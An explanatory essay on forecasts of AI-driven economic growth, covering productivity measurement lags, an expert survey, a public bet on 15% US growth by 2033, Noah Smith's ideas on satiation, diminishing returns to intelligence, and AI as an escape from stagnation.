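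Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns ten of them to redesigning its work. Measured output falls from 100 to 90, although the ten are producing something valuable. If the new system later raises output to 120 with the same staff, measured productivity rises by a third, but the real improvement over the starting point is a fifth. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that, for some earlier technologies, the statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade.

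The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI has failed. It also makes the optimists' claim hard to test, since they can interpret slow growth as a sign of investment and fast growth as the returns on it. If those returns have begun, as Brynjolfsson believes, current figures may overstate the productivity gains.

Better timing in the statistics would still miss some of AI's benefits, because GDP counts a service at its price. DeLong (2026), in *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, expects most of the benefit from AI to go to users who pay little or nothing for it. He predicts enormous investment, tiny gains in measured GDP and no large productivity boom. Like the almost free computer code in Coey's example, such benefits would not count towards a forecast of GDP growth.

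### How long the lag might last

Moll and Imas make the fullest argument that AI's effect on growth will be delayed. They expect "long and variable lags", a phrase they borrow from Milton Friedman's work on monetary policy. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that this is not a forecast, though they have bet money against very fast growth.

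They recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in fifteen years, and then calculating the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6%. They suspect most people would give lower forecasts if asked this way.

Moll and Imas acknowledge that delay complicates this arithmetic. If the economy grows 2% a year for seven years and still doubles by year fifteen, it must grow about 7% a year for the remaining eight. A long lag followed by rapid adoption could therefore produce a higher peak growth rate than steady progress would.

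Slow adoption is only part of Moll and Imas's argument. Double-digit growth would also require people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, firms to find buyers and invest, AI to speed up research, and cyberattacks not to destroy much of the gain. According to Syverson, earlier general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4% to 5% growth would need roughly twice that, so they already expect AI to have a larger or faster effect than electricity or computing did.

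Optimists reply that the electricity precedent is misleading because AI can spread faster, as Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* argues. Firms don't need to wire a building or wait for an old plant to wear out, because they can use AI through computers they already own and instruct it in ordinary language. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start, and AI could help older ones redesign their work by spreading know-how. A sufficiently capable agent might also take over an existing job without any redesign, much as a new employee would.

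This reply is persuasive for software and office work but weaker for factories, hospitals and building sites, where firms would still need new equipment, permission or both. The surveys from 2024 and 2025 also pose a problem for it, because daily use at work barely rose even though millions of workers could already use a chatbot at almost no cost. Agents that need less help from their users could change that, and adoption data from 2026 onwards will be a much better test than the surveys Smith had in April.

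Smith doubts that slow adoption fully explains why forecasters expect so little growth. In *Roundup #80* he discussed a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which no group predicted growth much above 5%, even with extremely capable AI. Some of the economists surveyed cited lags of several decades with earlier technologies. Smith thought "there must be more to the story", and suggested that people in rich countries might be running out of things to want.

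## Smith on the limits of demand and the value of more intelligence

Smith suggests that people in rich countries may be running out of things to want, based on his reading of a single survey. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the American public how AI would affect the US economy. They collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026, and only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey.

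Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can finish coding tasks that take a person five days, write good novels and run laboratories with some human help. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes a rapid scenario in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use AI.

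The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual GDP growth if the rapid scenario comes true. The last column gives the rate that the typical respondent thought growth had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

| Group | Average probability of rapid scenario | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | High case, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
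| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| General public | 18% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Smith called 5.3% the AI experts' "most optimistic scenario" and concluded that no group expected an economic take-off. His conclusion is true of the typical respondent, but 5.3% is a median, and a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% in those years. In a companion survey with 126 AI experts, the median was 6.0%, and a quarter expected more than 11%.

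The survey also left a fifteen-year gap between its two periods. One economist pointed out that if most firms adopted AI between 2040 and 2045, growth could be much lower in the following five years. So a respondent could expect a boom in the 2030s and still give a low figure for the late 2040s.

### Whether people are running out of wants

Smith suggested that, besides expecting bottlenecks and slow adoption, respondents might suspect, "perhaps subconsciously", that people in developed countries are close to satiation, the point at which they want few more goods and services. If so, even a godlike AI would add little of value. Smith ended by saying that he should think about this more.

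The respondents' explanations give it little support. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, political instability and shortages of chips and electricity. One economist did expect weak demand to limit growth, but because AI's gains would go to too few people, leaving others without the income, rather than the desire, to buy more. Another, writing about employment, thought John Maynard Keynes's prediction of a 15-hour working week might not have been far off. That is closer to satiation, but it was not a common theme.

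Stated reasons can't rule out a subconscious one, but the forecasts themselves offer a better test. Suppose that output per hour doubles and people want only 30% more goods. They could produce them in 35% fewer hours, so labour productivity would rise much faster than GDP. In the survey's rapid scenario, however, every group's forecast for labour productivity growth in the late 2040s is within about half a percentage point of its forecast for GDP growth. The respondents seem to doubt that the economy will be able to produce vastly more, whatever people want. (Satiation could leave hours unchanged if people kept working to make things they barely valued, but it is hard to see why they would.)

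Respondents may simply have started from past growth rates. Superforecasters relied mainly on historical trends, and several economists noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how hard it is to change such starting points. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25%. After they had read each other's arguments, the superforecasters' figure fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up project, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's case, and their views didn't converge either.

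Bottlenecks alone can also produce forecasts this low, as they do in the historical version of Jones and Tonetti's model, which has no satiation. But they don't fully resolve Smith's puzzle. In the rapid scenario, cheap robots that outperform people at most physical work would have existed for fifteen years by 2045, and most growth models would predict far more than 3.5% growth by then. Respondents who expect so little growth must be assuming very long delays, very durable legal limits or some obstacle they did not describe.

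As a claim about the economy, satiation is also hard to reconcile with Smith's argument from bottlenecks, in which people still want houses and nursing but the economy can't supply them quickly. Households with several times the average income spend far more than average ones, so most people are probably far from having all they want. New products also create demand. Few people a century ago wanted an MRI scan, and a treatment that added ten healthy years to life would find buyers in any rich country.

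Poorer countries have much more unmet demand. Income per head in the United States is roughly three and a half times the world average, after adjusting for price differences. If the whole world reached the American level in twenty years while American income stayed flat, world output per head would grow by about 6.5% a year. Satiation in rich countries would leave room for very fast world growth, though far below 20%. Satiation could have a larger effect on American GDP, the subject of the survey question. Foreign customers can pay for American exports only with their own goods, services or assets, and satiated Americans would have little use for more of them.

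### A bet on 15% growth

A few people have bet large sums on much faster growth than the survey's respondents expected. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gives the terms, which the bettors agreed in August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per head rises by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on that outcome, and Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho $200,000.

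The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump doesn't count. If output fell from 100 to 85 and then returned to 100, it would have grown by nearly 18% from the bottom but not at all from the peak.

The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even if its probability of winning is 20%. It should believe that the probability is higher than that, and Moll's side should believe that it is lower. The fast-growth side may need well over 20%, since it would win only when everyone was much richer and an extra dollar mattered less. But the odds were agreed among five people, one of whom supplied two-thirds of the money, so they are poor evidence of what investors in general believe.

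By September, new stakes had raised the bet's total to $425,000. In *Roundup #88*, Smith (2026) noted that most of the fast-growth side were AI researchers and most of the opposing side were economists. He called the bet an exaggerated version of the split in the survey, because the fast-growth side forecast 15% growth while AI experts in the survey had forecast only 5.3%.

The two groups may be closer than this comparison suggests. At 4:1 odds, a person can sensibly bet on 15% growth while thinking it probably won't happen. The 5.3% is also an average over five years. One year of 15% growth and four of 2.5% average 4.9%, so a single year of 15% growth could fit within the experts' forecast. The difference in dates widens the gap, though. The bettors have until 2033, and the AI experts expected only 3.7% growth for the years up to 2029, even in the rapid scenario. Most of these experts would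 presumably refuse the bet at these odds.

The bet has a lower threshold than Smith's forecast but a much earlier deadline, so Moll could win even if Smith were wrong.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

In mid-2026, Smith considered another possible limit, that greater intelligence may be less useful than people assume. He wrote on Noahpinion that machines smarter than people were "certainly here", yet daily life had hardly changed. Some writers blamed bottlenecks, while others proposed that intelligence has diminishing returns, so that a mind far above the human level would achieve only a little more than a human one.

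François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI, compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. He thinks intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and that this efficiency has a maximum. He accepts that people fall short of the maximum and that machines have faster processing and better memory, but thinks people can get most of those advantages from ordinary computers.

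The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a similar view on irreducible error, the part of an outcome that nobody could predict from the available information. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecaster will always guess heads and be wrong 30% of the time. A person who has noticed the pattern does as well as any machine could. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of real life is like this, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

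Chaos makes prediction hard even where nothing is random, because small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, measuring ten times as precisely extends a useful forecast by only 6.6 days, and measuring a hundred times as precisely extends it by 13. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, adds that reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts, but new facts have to come from observation and experiment.

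Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" when recommending a restaurant, and that AI might never do much better at such tasks. In the 2026 post he still treated the hypothesis as possible but not established.

Any such limit doesn't apply to every field, as results in mathematics show. Smith's post mentions an AI model that had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on 20 November, Smith (2026) quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. These results fit Sosin's version of the argument, in which AI excels where answers are easy to check and the problem contains all the facts needed. They offer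 little guidance about elections, diseases or markets.

In the same November post, Smith wrote that he was increasingly sceptical that debates about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter. He had earlier published guest posts in which Ramez Naam argued that no such explosion is imminent.

### Three routes to large gains

Smith sees at least three ways AI could raise productivity enormously, even if it never becomes much wiser than the wisest people. All of them depend on AI being a computer as well as a mind.

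The first, which he calls "smart matter", is that people can manufacture AI workers. The supply of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but a company can add AI agents by building data centres. Robots could similarly expand the supply of physical workers, helped by better batteries. They can also be much smaller than the computers that control them. Smith imagines a robot the size of an ant controlled by a data centre as big as a football field.

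This would ease shortages of labour, including in research, building and care. It is also the first step in the feedback loop behind explosive growth, but Smith says output will not explode to infinity. He predicts that each person will eventually have far more machinery to work with, amounting to "another industrial revolution".

The outcome depends on how much work still needs people. In a textbook growth model where machines and other capital earn a share α of income, doubling the ratio of capital to output eventually raises output per worker by a factor of 2^(α/(1 − α)). With α at one-third, roughly its traditional value, output per worker rises by 41%. With α at two-thirds it rises fourfold, and at 0.9 it rises 512-fold. As α approaches one, the limit disappears and investment alone can sustain growth. Smith's industrial revolution and the optimists' explosion therefore come from the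 same process but differ in how far automation goes.

The data-centre boom is good evidence that companies can multiply digital workers quickly, but the evidence for robots is much weaker. Smith notes that the United States employs slightly more long-distance lorry drivers than it did a decade ago. More workers of either kind also wouldn't create land or planning permission.

Smith's second route concerns tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the company does this, because each employee has learned different small tricks. A rival can't steal the method by hacking a computer or hiring a few engineers. He thinks Chinese rare-earth refiners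 have a similar advantage after four decades of small improvements in separating the metals.

AI might shorten that process. An American refiner could record its workers with smart glasses and gloves, put sensors throughout the plant, and have AI suggest small changes to test. Lagging firms would catch up faster, and leading firms could improve faster too. Smith asks readers to imagine every company optimising its production five times as quickly, so that four decades of improvements would take eight years. He also thinks this might weaken the incentive to innovate, since rivals could soon match any firm that did.

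This route would speed up the spread of know-how between firms, which is slow and accounts for part of the diffusion lag. But Smith gives no example of a plant that has done it. The refiner in his example can record only its own staff, who don't know the Chinese tricks, so AI would have to rediscover them through experiments. These experiments take time because someone has to run each batch and measure the result. Workers may also resist recordings that could help replace them.

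Catching up is also a one-off gain. If the average firm were half as productive as the best and closed the gap in ten years, its productivity would grow an extra 7.2% a year for that decade, then at the same rate as the leaders'. The gain to the whole economy would be smaller if it came mainly in manufacturing, which Smith has described as a fairly small sector.

The third route is the most speculative. Smith suggests that some parts of nature and society follow "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain but that AI could still use. Language is his main example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation and made little progress, but language models learned to converse from vast amounts of text. Smith wonders whether plasma, turbulence, new materials or even economies work the same way.

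Cloud laws would ease the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, because AI could make discoveries that no group of people could. They would also be a reply to Chollet, because people working together have to divide a problem into pieces and explain them to each other, while AI can work with the whole pattern at once.

Protein structure is a plausible second example. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins without a short set of rules that a biologist could apply by hand. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined through decades of experiments. Economists have no comparable data. They can observe only a few hundred countries and a limited number of recessions, and people change their behaviour when governments change policy. Where data are scarce, researchers would still have to collect more before AI could find any cloud laws.

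Smith's hope for the social sciences also conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If politics follows cloud laws, AI should eventually forecast elections much better than trained people do. If it never does, despite plenty of data, irreducible error is the better explanation. Physical science could have cloud laws in either case.

### AI as an escape from stagnation

Smith's view of where humanity was heading without AI helps explain his enthusiasm for it. Near the end of *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he said that humanity had been "hitting a wall". Birth rates had fallen too low to maintain the population, and social media was lowering them further and degrading public debate. Ideas were also getting harder to find, as the economists Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb had shown. Smith said the best minds were already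 doing research, so hiring more researchers meant bringing in less able people to try chemicals more or less at random.

He compared this with the centuries before industrialisation, when populations repeatedly grew until they ran short of food or wood. Steam power and science ended that pattern, though the industrial age also brought Nazism, communism and nuclear weapons. Smith thinks AI could be a similar escape. He was glad that humanity had "rolled the dice again", even though AI might also destroy civilisation.

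Growth theory supports the economic part of this argument. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, technology improves by about 1.3% a year if research effort grows by 4% a year. If research effort stops growing because the population is shrinking and no more workers can move into research, the rate of technological progress gradually falls to zero. AI systems that do research could keep progress going. On this view, AI that kept growth at 2% for another century would be enormously valuable, even though such growth would not be explosive.

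The argument is weaker over the twenty years Smith considers. Populations shrink slowly, countries such as China and India can still train many more researchers, and American growth had not collapsed before AI arrived. The argument also fits poorly with satiation, because if people in rich countries had nearly everything they wanted, a shortage of new ideas would hurt them much less, at least as consumers.
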